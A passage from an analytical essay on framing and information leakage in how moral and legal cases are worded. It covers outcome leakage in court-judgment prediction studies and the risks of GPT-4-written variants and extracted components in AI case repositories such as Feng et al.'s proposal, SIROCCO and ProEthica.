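Another reply is that readers may be right to infer something from the wording. This reply, which McDonald and colleagues set aside, also underlies Fisher's exceptions to description invariance. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie developed it in a 2006 paper.

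Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are also information equivalent if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no further information relevant to the decision. "200 of the 600 will be saved" and "400 of the 600 will die" are logically equivalent, but a reader also learns which wording the writer chose. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what she can infer from that choice.

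People's choice of words conveys information beyond the literal meaning. They are more likely to call a cup at the halfway line "half empty" if it was full before. Sher and McKenzie also asked people to report a research team's record to a manager. People were more likely to mention how many projects had succeeded if the team had been described as impressive. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding to a real, though imperfect, sign of quality.

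*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that such inferences can cause a framing effect. Students rated a basketball player's value to a team at 4.93 out of 10 if they read that he "made 40%" of his shots, and at 3.42 if they read that he "missed 60%". Other students read one of the two wordings and, instead of rating him, guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Their average guess was 42 per cent after "made" and 49 per cent after "missed".

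The researchers then passed each guess to another student, who read the player's record in both wordings. Students given a guess from a "made" reader rated him at 5.50, and those given a guess from a "missed" reader rated him at 4.46. They had all read the same description, so the guesses must have caused the difference. The text also described his performance as "quite unusual", which may have enlarged the effect by leading readers to place typical players further from him.

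In a second experiment, people who knew more about basketball showed a smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew how often players usually score and didn't need the wording as a hint. This may also help explain why philosophers did no better than others on moral cases, since training in ethics doesn't teach them a normal number of deaths to compare with 400.

An invented example shows how much one word can reveal. A reader doesn't know whether the writer of a text favours the health policy it describes, and starts with even odds. Writers who favour a policy write that it "saved" lives 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise mention the deaths. Writers who don't favour it use "saved" 30 per cent of the time. After reading "saved", the probability that this writer favours the policy is

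> (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the text mentions the deaths instead, the probability is

> (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22

These figures resemble the 72 and 22 per cent in the disease problem only by coincidence. If both kinds of writers used "saved" equally often, seeing the word would leave the probability at 0.5.

The reader has learned about the writer's opinion, not whether the policy is good. Suppose that writers favour 60 per cent of good policies and 40 per cent of bad ones. Then "saved" appears in 60 per cent of texts about good policies and 50 per cent of texts about bad ones. If the reader initially thought the policy was equally likely to be good or bad, seeing "saved" raises the probability that it is good only to 0.60 / 1.10, or about 55 per cent. So a reader can be right to treat the word as evidence that the policy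 is good and still give it far too much weight.

Leakage also doesn't clearly explain the disease problem. Both programmes appear in the same wording, so "saved" doesn't tell the reader which one the writer prefers. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established the necessary link between how writers choose the wording in such problems and which option that wording would give readers a reason to take. This seriously limits the defence, because the disease problem and its variants supplied about 85 per cent of the effects in the meta-analysis.

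### Readings and values that could justify both answers

In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel offered another defence of people's answers to the disease problem. Readers may take each number as a minimum, so that they understand "at least 200 people will be saved" or "at least 400 people will die". If at least 200 will be saved, the certain programme may save more people than the gamble, which saves 200 on average, so the certain programme is the better choice. If at least 400 will die, the gamble is better, because its average is 400 deaths and more than that may die under the certain programme. People who read the numbers this way would be right to switch programmes when the wording changes.

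Mandel found that readers who took the numbers to mean "at least" were more likely to show the effect. But Fisher cites later experiments with more precise wording, which showed that such readings can't explain the whole effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that people also show framing effects in gambles for money, where "at least" is an implausible reading. In a 1995 experiment, Anton Kühberger stated the certain result in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, and the framing effect disappeared. That fits Mandel's explanation, since the full wording rules out "at least". It also fits a simpler explanation, that people think about both groups when the text mentions both.

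The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when readers understand the facts perfectly. He focuses on people whose values conflict, like the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Leaving may seem right when described as serving his country but wrong when described as abandoning his mother. Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to consider both descriptions and ask what each leaves out. If the conflict remains unresolved, the person's preference may depend on the description without any failure of reasoning.

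McKenzie and colleagues develop a related argument about incomplete preferences. A person's values may not rank two options, as when someone values a hat at between $10 and $20 but has no exact figure in mind. If neither option is better, a person who chooses differently when the wording changes isn't necessarily making a mistake. Bermúdez doesn't apply his theory to the disease problem, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that he has explained it.

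Fisher sees no need to restrict description invariance as much as Bermúdez does. She argues that researchers can't show that people often violate the principle until they rule out that people understood the two texts differently, so its supposed conflict with human behaviour is a poor reason to weaken it. Her reply seems stronger for percentages than for Sartre's student, who knows that both descriptions fit the same journey.

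This does little to help an intuitionist who believes that each moral case has one correct verdict. If a judge's values leave open whether Ruth was right to report Tom, it may be permissible to answer yes after reading "12 per cent false" and no after reading "88 per cent accurate". But then the answer depends on the wording, so neither answer is evidence that Ruth was right or wrong.

### Whether readers consider the writer's choice

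If people respond to frames because frames leak information, they should respond less when they know that the speaker had no choice of wording or wanted to mislead them. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both predictions in six experiments with 1,211 people. In some versions the speaker seemed less free to choose the wording, and in others the speaker and listener were competing instead of cooperating.

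Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, whether the same people read both wordings or different people read each one. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced it only sometimes, mainly when the same people read both. The researchers conclude that people can adapt to how informative a frame is, and that competition prompts them to think about this more readily than the speaker's lack of choice does.

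The result for competition is good evidence against the view that words such as "saved" simply trigger pleasant associations, since the words were just as pleasant when a competitor used them. The weaker result for limited choice suggests that people's inferences are not very exact. A speaker who has to use a certain wording reveals nothing by using it, so ideal reasoners would ignore the wording, but many readers apparently treated it as a hint even when they had little reason to.

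People also often defend their sensitivity to wording. In an unpublished experiment described by McKenzie and colleagues, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". Arguments for and against description invariance made no significant difference to their answers. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Responding to the wording is reasonable when a doctor knows more than the patient and wants to help, but that doesn't mean the patient should give it as much weight as most people would.

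### When the writer is a curator

The argument from leakage applies better to a case repository than to most framing experiments. Experimenters assign wordings at random, so participants can learn nothing from which one they receive. But a repository's curator, who selects, writes or edits the cases, chooses the wording. A curator who thinks a policy was justified will probably write about the lives it saved, perhaps without noticing, and a reader who infers the curator's opinion from this may be right.

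But the repository usually states the verdict as well. If the curator wrote both the description and the verdict, a reader who takes one as support for the other may be counting one opinion twice. The same problem affects anyone who checks the collection. Suppose a second reviewer reads only the descriptions, writes down a verdict for each, and agrees with the curator 90 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the curator's wording rather than the facts. Even if the reviewer judged reasonably, the agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct than it would be if the reviewer had learned the facts from someone else.

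Reading more cases by the same curator can make this worse. With the figures from the invented example, one use of "saved" raises the probability that the writer favours a policy to 73 per cent. A reader who treated three texts about the same policy as independent hints would reach

> 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 0.95

If the curator wrote all three texts and always uses the same word for the same policy, the second and third add no evidence, and the reader should have stayed at 73 per cent. A reader who sees only the finished texts may not know how many people wrote them.

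Competition made readers more cautious in the experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues, but a repository gives them little reason for caution because it looks like a reference work, and people expect its writers to be helpful. A curator who wants a particular verdict could influence readers more easily than an opposing lawyer who used the same words. Making every curator use the same wording would stop the choice from revealing an individual's opinion, but it might not remove the framing effect, since limiting the speaker's choice only sometimes reduced it.

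The curator's question needs as much care as the description. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people who read the same vignettes were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words are not equivalent, so answering differently need not be irrational. But if one curator asks whether acts are wrong, another asks whether they are blameworthy, and both record the answers as "condemned", a later reader will mistake the difference between the questions for a moral difference between the cases.

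Cases that people's values leave open are harder to record. If a curator writes that a programme "saved 200 people", most readers may approve, and the repository will store "permissible". If the curator had written that 400 people died, it might have stored the opposite. Bermúdez could say that neither group of readers made a mistake. Yet the repository will contain only one verdict, and someone who uses it as a precedent can't tell that the other was just as reasonable.

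## Case facts written after the verdict

A curator who writes up a finished case already knows how it ended, and so does a judge who writes a judgment. Suppose the company dismisses Tom over the two dinners and he complains to an employment tribunal. The judge hears both sides, decides, and then writes a judgment setting out the facts and the reasons. If Tom has won, the judge has to explain why, so the colleague whom Ruth treated more leniently will probably get a paragraph. If Tom has lost, the judge may use that space for the statement he signed. Someone who later reads only the facts will easily guess who won, and may conclude that the case was easy to decide.

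Outcome leakage occurs when words in a statement of facts reveal the decision already reached, whereas the information leakage in "saved" and "lost" reveals only what the writer probably believes. The words can state the outcome, as in "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out", or hint at it, as in "the claimant failed to". A judge's selection of facts can also reveal the verdict, even when no single phrase does.

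Courts provide the clearest evidence because they publish thousands of judgments that state the facts and the outcome separately. Researchers can give a computer program only the facts and count how often it correctly predicts who won.

### Early predictions of human rights judgments

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. For *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 of its cases about torture, fair trials and private life. The Court had found a violation in half of them, so guessing would have been right half the time. A program that counted words, short phrases and topics correctly predicted the outcome in 79 per cent of cases on average. The facts section was the best predictor. The researchers thought this fitted legal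 realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case rather than to legal rules.

But the Court writes the facts section itself. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might tailor the facts to the outcome it preferred, and gave three reasons to think the effect was limited. The Court usually takes its facts from national courts, so more than one decision-maker has checked them. It has to appear impartial, which makes it unlikely to leave out a crucial event. And the parties usually dispute the legal significance of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

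These are good reasons to believe the facts are true, but weaker reasons to think their selection is neutral. Ruth and Tom could both accept every sentence in either version of the expense claim. Chlapanis, Galanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) point out in *LAR-ECHR* that the judges also write up each party's arguments in a way that supports the judges' own reasoning, so adding those arguments may not restore the balance.

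Many researchers went on to try to predict verdicts from published judgments. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 such papers in 2023 and found that only 12, or 7 per cent, really predicted court decisions. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, explain that most of the others gave the program text from the final judgment, including the verdict. They class this as data leakage, in which a program has access during testing to information it would not have in real use. Data leakage affects hundreds of papers across the sciences.

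A real forecast can use only documents that existed before the decision. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that forecasts the human rights court's decisions from case summaries the court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before the judgment. Its forecasts were correct about 70 per cent of the time.

### The same cases before and after judgment

When the Court takes a complaint forward, it may send the state concerned a summary of the applicant's account, with questions to answer. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues matched these summaries with the facts sections that the Court later published for the same cases. They trained the same kinds of program on either the summaries or the facts sections from earlier years, then tested them on the next year's cases.

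They scored each program with the F-score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the program's "violation" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the real violations that it found:

> F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F-score averages the F-score for "violation" with the one for "no violation". A perfect program scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. These are the results for a neural language model and for a simpler program that weighs words and phrases:

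| Year of the test cases | Neural model: final facts | Neural model: early summary | Simpler program: final facts | Simpler program: early summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In four of the five years, both programs did much worse with the early summaries than with the final facts. The final facts were slightly longer, averaging 2,000 words to the summaries' 1,800, but when the researchers cut them to the length of the summaries, the simpler program did about as well as before. The researchers took this as a sign that the verdict had affected how the Court described the facts.

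Medvedeva and colleagues also offered a rival explanation, that the final facts may predict the verdict better because they are more complete. The early summary contains only the applicant's side, while the Court writes the final facts after hearing from the state and investigating. In support, the researchers pointed out that programs using the summaries were better at recognising violations than non-violations, as one might expect if the text favoured the applicant. This is weak evidence, since violations were more common in the test cases and random guessing would also score higher on the more common outcome.

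A third explanation is that stock wording and formatting can reveal the outcome, regardless of how judges select facts. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, examined another collection from the same court. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were complaints that the Court had declared inadmissible, which were labelled "no violation". Almost all of these began with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, which other judgments put in a separate section. The word "represented" was therefore a strong clue to the outcome, and so were the paragraph numbers.

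Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible cases as "no violation", and their neural model used only the opening part of each text, so it may have reached 0.92 partly by recognising a type of document. The early summaries offered no such clue because they were all the same type. In the final facts, the neural model found 93 per cent of the violations in 2019 but only 38 per cent in 2020. The relation between facts and verdicts is unlikely to have changed so much in a year, and a change in layout might explain the drop. This is a guess, because the researchers looked for a change in the format of the judgments and found none.

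We can therefore be confident that verdicts are usually easier to predict from the published facts than from the early summaries, but not that this is mainly because judges tailor the facts. To find out, researchers would need an account that was written before the decision and covers both sides as fully as the judgment does.

An institution's categories can make a case's outcome easier to predict, even when staff assign them before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues describe work by Branting and others on misconduct complaints against American lawyers. Programs given only the complaints could hardly predict whether the bar association would investigate, with an F-score of 0.52 at best. Adding the allegation codes that intake staff had assigned raised the score to 0.70. The staff may have recognised the serious complaints, or their codes may have influenced the decision to investigate.

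### Revealing phrases in employment claims

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) looked for leakage within judgments instead of comparing two kinds of document. It used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. One decision often settles several claims. For example, a worker may claim for both unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and win one but lose the other. Claimants won 39.5 per cent of the claims and lost 48.8 per cent. The rest had some other outcome, such as an order for more evidence.

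The programs got only a few words describing the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words, not the judgments. A language model wrote the summaries under instructions meant to exclude the outcome. Another model, DeepSeek, read the judgments and labelled the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training. A human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the other 1,128, which were used for testing.

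Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts and marked any text that gave the outcome away. At least one of them marked the text for 289 of the 1,128 claims, or 25.6 per cent, so the instructions to the summarising model had often failed. The true figure could be higher, because the students' guidelines concentrated on explicitly stated outcomes, or lower, because one student's mark was enough to count a claim.

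All but one of the trained programs did better on the marked claims than on the others. The exception counted only single words, and Watson and colleagues think it missed the leaks because most of them take several words to express. To study those phrases, they used a program that counted the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases in the texts. They asked DeepSeek to pick out the phrases that plausibly disclosed the outcome, without showing it the outcomes or how much weight the program gave each phrase. DeepSeek chose 200, or 4 per cent, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The program relied more on these phrases than on most others.

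Three experiments then tested how much the 200 phrases mattered. The scores are macro F-scores multiplied by 100, averaged over wins, losses and other outcomes:

| Who or what made the predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Phrase-counting program, all phrases | 62.27 |
| The same program, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims only | 60.85 |
| The program retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
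| A program trained only on the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| DeepSeek, after five examples | 54 |
| The law students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, without examples | 47 |

If the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection, a program that always answered "loss" would score about 22. The 200 phrases therefore contain a lot of information about the outcome. Removing them only from the test claims lowered the score by 1.4 points, which suggests that the original program relied on them a little. Retraining without them recovered about half of that drop.

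The program that used only the 200 phrases beat the law students, who read the full summaries, including those phrases. This is less impressive than it seems because the program had learned from 32,030 labelled claims, while the students relied on their general knowledge of employment law and were expected to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. A phrase can be useful to a program trained on that many claims even if a person would learn nothing from it.

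Some of the phrases may not be leaks. The program associated "unauthorised deduction from" with winning, but the phrase looks like part of the name of a claim about withheld wages, which a worker would use before any hearing. If these claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is a legitimate basis for a forecast. The score of 56 shows that a few phrases can predict outcomes well, but some of that predictive power probably comes from phrases that don't reveal the decision.

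A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged whether each of 30 sampled phrases revealed the verdict, and they agreed on only 73 per cent of them. DeepSeek's judgements matched the PhD candidate's on 67 per cent and the professor's on 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Watson and colleagues reply that the experiments need a list that covers many of the most revealing phrases, not a perfect one. An imperfect list is reasonable if the aim is to show that programs exploit such phrases, but it is a bigger problem for the claim that a program can do without them, because any revealing phrase that DeepSeek missed was still there when the researchers retrained the program.

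### Whether masking can remove the selection of facts

After retraining, the program scored only 0.65 points lower than the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that programs can extract genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are removed, and that researchers can therefore keep using published judgments if they first check them for leakage. The experiment shows that the program didn't need those 200 phrases, but it may have relied instead on legitimate facts, other revealing phrases, or patterns in which facts the judges chose to mention.

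An invented calculation shows why masking phrases can't remove those patterns. Suppose that half of dismissed employees win their claims. In 40 per cent of all cases, whether won or lost, the employer had treated a colleague more leniently, so this fact does not help to predict who wins. But judges mention it in 90 per cent of the cases where it is true and the employee wins, because it supports the decision, and in only 30 per cent of those where it is true and the employee loses. If the written facts mention the colleague, the probability that the employee won is

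> (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

The fact is equally common among winners and losers, but the program can predict the verdict from whether the text mentions it. The sentence "Ruth had let a colleague correct a similar claim" contains no revealing phrase, so masking would not remove it. Deleting the sentence would remove the clue, but it would also remove a fact that a fair judge would want to know. Deletion also cannot restore the fact to judgments that omitted it.

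Santosh and colleagues used a more thorough method than masking a list of words. They trained simple programs to find words that predicted the outcome, and an expert on the human rights court sorted these words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. They then trained a predictor to predict outcomes while retaining as little information as possible about the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the state concerned. After this training, the passages the predictor gave most weight to more closely matched the ones experts considered relevant.

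This works for a word like "represented", which is irrelevant to whether a state violated someone's rights. But an expert would rightly classify the treatment of Tom's colleague as legally relevant and leave it in. The expert can't tell from the text alone how often judges omitted the same fact when they decided the other way.

Facts written after a verdict don't always reveal it, though. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the relevant national law and the human rights court's own account of the facts in recent freedom of expression cases. The model agreed with the court in 77 to 82 per cent of 22 cases, depending on its instructions, while always answering "violation" would have matched the court in 77 per cent.

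One of those cases concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful. The Court had accepted that it was lawful, noting that the parties did not dispute this. That information came from their submissions, which the model had not received. So even facts that the Court finalised after its decision could omit something that mattered to that decision.

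The sample is too small to rule out a moderate amount of leakage, since a single case accounts for the difference between 77 and 82 per cent. Raina and colleagues also did not train GPT-5.4 to predict this court's verdicts, whereas the programs that did so well with the final facts had learned from between 640 and 1,806 labelled cases. DeepSeek similarly had no special training for the tribunal claims, and it also did worse than the trained programs. Much of the leakage may therefore come from a court's writing habits, which mainly help programs trained to link them with outcomes.

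### Cases written up after an ethics committee has decided

Like courts, ethics committees discuss and decide a case before anyone writes it up for teaching or for a case repository. Engineering ethics boards also write their published opinions after reaching a decision, and some developers have turned these opinions into AI cases. The writer has to make the decision understandable, which is easiest to do by choosing facts that support it. Arras's description of Baby Boy Johnson's parents as "denying the inevitable" may work much as "failed to" does in a judgment.

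The selection of facts could be more one-sided in ethics than in law. Aletras and colleagues trusted the human rights court's facts partly because national courts had already examined them and because both parties could object. An ethics committee usually has no earlier court findings to rely on. The staff who asked for its advice may also have supplied most of the facts, and the patient may never see the published case. But a committee member who knows that colleagues will read the account has some reason to be fair.

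The figures from the court studies don't carry over to ethics committee cases. Tribunals produce thousands of decisions in similar language, so a program can learn which phrases go with losing. Ethics committees write up far fewer cases, in a less uniform style. Their accounts also often mix the facts with the decision, which makes leakage harder to measure. A general language model could still respond to the meaning of "denying the inevitable" without having seen the phrase in other cases.

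Leakage defeats the purpose of a forecasting task, but a case repository usually gives its readers the verdict openly. In a repository, leakage becomes a problem when someone checks the verdicts by hiding them and asking a reviewer or a model to judge the facts. It can then inflate agreement, just as a curator's wording can. A model may also have seen the verdict in a famous case, such as Dax Cowart's, during training. Raina and colleagues used recent judgments because their early experiments showed that models memorised older ones, especially well-known ones.

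A model that uses the repository to judge new cases faces another difficulty. The stored cases describe events as they looked after a decision, while the new case might be a nurse's first account of a disagreement, with one side missing. Medvedeva and colleagues trained and tested each program on the same kind of text, so their results don't show how well a program trained on finished judgments would do on early summaries, which is closer to how a model would use the repository. Such a program would probably do worse, since some of the clues it had learned would be missing.

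Committees should not necessarily prefer descriptions written before they meet. In the court data, the early summaries were one-sided, and the facts written later drew on an investigation. Similarly, if a committee asks Mr. Jones why he keeps leaving his room, an account written afterwards can include his answer. That answer may be the most important fact in the case, and the staff who first described him as a "problem patient" might not have known it.

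The later account may still make the decision look easier than it was. Suppose the committee argued for two hours about whether to lock Mr. Jones in and narrowly decided against it after hearing that nobody answered his bell. The published case might describe the bell in detail and mention only briefly that he had walked through a ward of patients with weak immune systems. A model that treats this case as a clear precedent could be too confident about the next patient who leaves his room, even if the committee was right about Mr. Jones.

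## How AI case repositories turn events into text

The committee member who writes up Mr. Jones's case has at least heard the discussion. A case in an AI repository can pass through several people and a language model, and most of these steps start with only the text produced by the previous one.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal for building such a collection to complement Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model with a written list of principles. A principle such as "be harmless" doesn't settle how a model should answer someone who wants legal advice, but judged examples might. Each case is a question that someone could put to an AI system, and the verdict is about which kinds of answer would be appropriate. Ruth's entry would be her question to a chatbot about Tom's claim, with a verdict on how the chatbot should reply.

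### From a forum post to a precedent

The researchers tried the first steps of their process on legal advice. They gathered 33 questions as "seed cases", many of them from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems. Each poster decided what to reveal, and the landlord or employer on the other side had no say. The researchers then chose which posts to keep and slightly edited some of them to protect identities and make them clearer. That is sensible, but editing for clarity can remove information. If a tenant's three confused sentences about a missed payment are edited into one tidy sentence, readers may lose a reason to wonder whether she is frightened or hiding something.

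Twenty legal experts, including lawyers from the United States and Britain and two law students, then discussed the seed cases in six online workshops in August 2023. The researchers also showed them five kinds of AI reply, modelled on the usual styles of OpenAI's models: a warning that the question breaks the content policy, a refusal that recommends seeing a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. The experts said which replies they would be content for the public to receive, and which features of the case affected their choice. Feng and colleagues call these features "key dimensions".

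The experts were deciding what belongs in M, the morally relevant content in the notation of description invariance. Asking people who know the field seems right, but they could only react to what the seed cases brought to mind, and they had to express their verdicts through five replies someone else had chosen.

GPT-4 wrote the new cases. It received a seed case, one of the experts' dimensions and a number n, which controlled how many variants it wrote and how finely they differed. Feng and colleagues reasoned that this task was well constrained because the model only had to change details along one dimension. But GPT-4 also chose the words for everything that was supposed to stay the same. If each of the 33 seed cases had five dimensions and GPT-4 wrote three variants for each dimension, it would write 495 variants, or about 94 per cent of the texts in the repository.

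In the last step, crowd workers would rate each of the five replies to a case on how appropriate it was and how likely it was to harm the worker or other people who asked the same question. Workers could also edit a case by changing the dimension and the number n or by rewriting the text, and the edited case would go back for rating. Feng and colleagues report no ratings from this step, and they were still looking for a way to tell when a case had received enough of them.

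The researchers also note that some cases would make weak precedents, either because people have no firm view about them or because they lack key details. Removing all such cases would make the collection cleaner, but it would also make people's questions look more complete, and their views more settled, than they are. Many real questions lack key details. The seed case that the researchers published as their example didn't mention several things the experts wanted to know.

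### The mobile-game case

In that example, the owner of a mobile-game company asks for legal advice. The games are free and earn money from small purchases, advertisements and the sale of player data. The experts named five relevant dimensions: where the company operates, whether the advertisers also collect data, whether children play, what kind of data the company collects, and how it words its terms of service.

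GPT-4 then wrote three variants along the second dimension, the advertisers' data practices. If only that dimension had changed, each variant would repeat the seed case and add a sentence about the advertisers. The texts differ in more than that:

| Element | Seed case | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' data practices | no information | they take no part in collecting data | they collect data but don't share it with the company | they collect data and share it with the company |
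| The company | "popular", with millions of users | "popular", with "a wide user base" | "successful", with millions of users | "prominent", with "a large footprint" |
| Telling players about data sales | "which we note in our terms of service" | "as stated in our terms of service" | "a fact we clearly communicate in our terms of service" | "which is disclosed in our terms of service" |
| What the owner asks | what the legal strategy should "include, consider, or be" | what it should include about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent | how "to ensure compliance" with such rules | how "to ensure adherence" to such rules |

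Feng and colleagues present the variants to illustrate their method and don't comment on these other differences. Some of them probably matter little, since few people would give a "prominent" company different advice from a "popular" one. But two of the variants also don't mention the millions of users, which could matter because some American privacy laws apply only to companies above a certain size.

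The word "clearly" in the second variant is a more serious problem. In the original case, the owner said only that the terms of service noted the data sales, which could be true even if the notice was somewhere nobody would read it. In the second variant, the owner claims to have told the players clearly. The experts had listed the wording of the terms of service as a separate dimension, so by their standard GPT-4 changed two relevant facts instead of one. If workers rated a detailed answer as more appropriate for this variant than for the third, it could be because the advertisers keep the data to themselves or because the company seems more honest.

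The closing question changed too. The original owner's open question might have been about how to obey the law or how to get away with as much as possible, but in the second and third variants the owner asks how to comply. A worker who worries about helping a company exploit its players has less reason to worry about these owners. All three variants also name the legal issues, including user consent, which the original owner never mentioned. That could affect which kind of reply seems best, because a vague request about "legal strategy" may need a follow-up question first, whereas an owner who asks about privacy, advertising and consent has already told the system what to cover.

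GPT-4 also added small signals about what matters. The first variant introduces the advertisers with "However", as if their absence from the data collection were a point in the company's favour. The third introduces them with "In this scenario", then continues with "In light of this", which prompts readers to base their answer on the data sharing. It also sounds like an exam question, because a person with a real company would hardly call it a scenario.

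The method has a reasonable defence. Feng and colleagues wanted the new cases to improve the collection's clarity as well as its coverage, and a more specific question is clearer. A repository whose variants each changed only one sentence would also be repetitive, and a model that used it might not recognise the same problem when it was worded differently. But curators who want varied wording need to vary it separately from the facts. In this example, the most reassuring description of the disclosure appears only with the second kind of advertiser, so the ratings could not show whether the description or the advertiser had made the difference.

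Crowd workers could have restored the original wording in the editing step. Feng and colleagues expected that step to catch nonsensical details, such as facts GPT-4 had invented or variants that did not suit the dimension. "Clearly" isn't nonsensical, so a worker who sees only the second variant has no reason to change it, and one comparing it with the seed case would have to notice a single adverb.

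### Entering cases by hand

Developers can try to avoid such accidents of wording by storing cases in a more regular form than prose. They have tested this approach in engineering ethics because the field has a large body of decided cases. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) set up a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to particular circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, and the board has published more than 650 opinions.

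Bruce McLaren built a program called SIROCCO to find the parts of the code and the past opinions that bear on a new case. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, started from the problem that nobody can define an abstract principle precisely enough to deduce what it requires. Engineers must put public safety first, for instance, but they can't deduce from that principle alone whether a particular crack in a beam justifies breaking a client's confidence. But experts often connect a principle to particular facts when they explain a decision. A collection of these connections defines the principle "extensionally", or by its instances.

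SIROCCO used the connections to predict which principles and earlier cases would be relevant. In McLaren's tests, it did better than both a version of itself without them and a program that searched the full text of the cases. This is evidence that a record of which facts the experts thought important predicts a case's precedents better than its full text does.

To store cases this way, someone has to translate each opinion into terms the program can compare. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, describe a limited language for this translation and a web tool meant to make case entries more consistent. They also tested how much small variations in a case's description affected the first stage of retrieval.

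A sensitivity test measures how much it matters if two people enter a case differently, but not how often they would. Researchers would have to test that by giving the same opinion to several people who could not consult each other and comparing what they entered. A limited vocabulary should help them agree about the words, since nobody could enter "betrayed" if the language had no such term. But someone entering Tom's case would still have to decide whether his act was "submitting a false claim" or "recovering a debt", and whether the colleague's treatment belonged in the record at all. This is Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions again, and a shorter list of terms makes the choice matter more because the record no longer contains the original sentence.

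### Extracting components with a language model

ProEthica, a recent successor to SIROCCO, gives most of this work to a language model. In Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, the program extracts nine kinds of component from an opinion. It uses an ontology, which is a structured vocabulary with definitions, to keep the model's labels consistent. The demonstration uses the board's Case 24-2, about an engineer who used AI in his or her work:

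| Component | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| Resources | 29 | a section of the code of ethics |
| Principles | 18 | Hold paramount public safety |
| Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
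| Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

A user checks the results of each step. In the demonstration, the user changed five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal chain. Those are few changes for more than 130 components. The extraction may have been good, or the user may have found it easier to accept a plausible label than to think of a better one.

The program also lists five alternatives the engineer did not pursue, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. This is an advantage over a bare vignette because it prompts whoever uses the record to ask what else the engineer could have done.

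However, ProEthica works from the whole opinion, including the board's analysis and conclusions, so its record may include facts that the board wrote to fit its decision. The examples show how facts and judgments can mix. "Engineer lacks AI competence" is listed as a state, alongside background facts, although a board might have to argue about whether an engineer is competent enough. One causal chain leads from lacking competence to violating an obligation, which is already a moral judgment. More than half of the components (74) are principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and only ten are events or actions, so the record largely describes how someone evaluated the case.

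Rauch and Weber deliberately include the board's conclusions because they want to test the system and build precedents for cases whose outcome is not yet known. But an engineer with a new problem can supply only the facts, so the model has to infer the obligations from them. The program then compares these inferred obligations with norms extracted from the board's finished reasoning.

### Two evaluations of ProEthica

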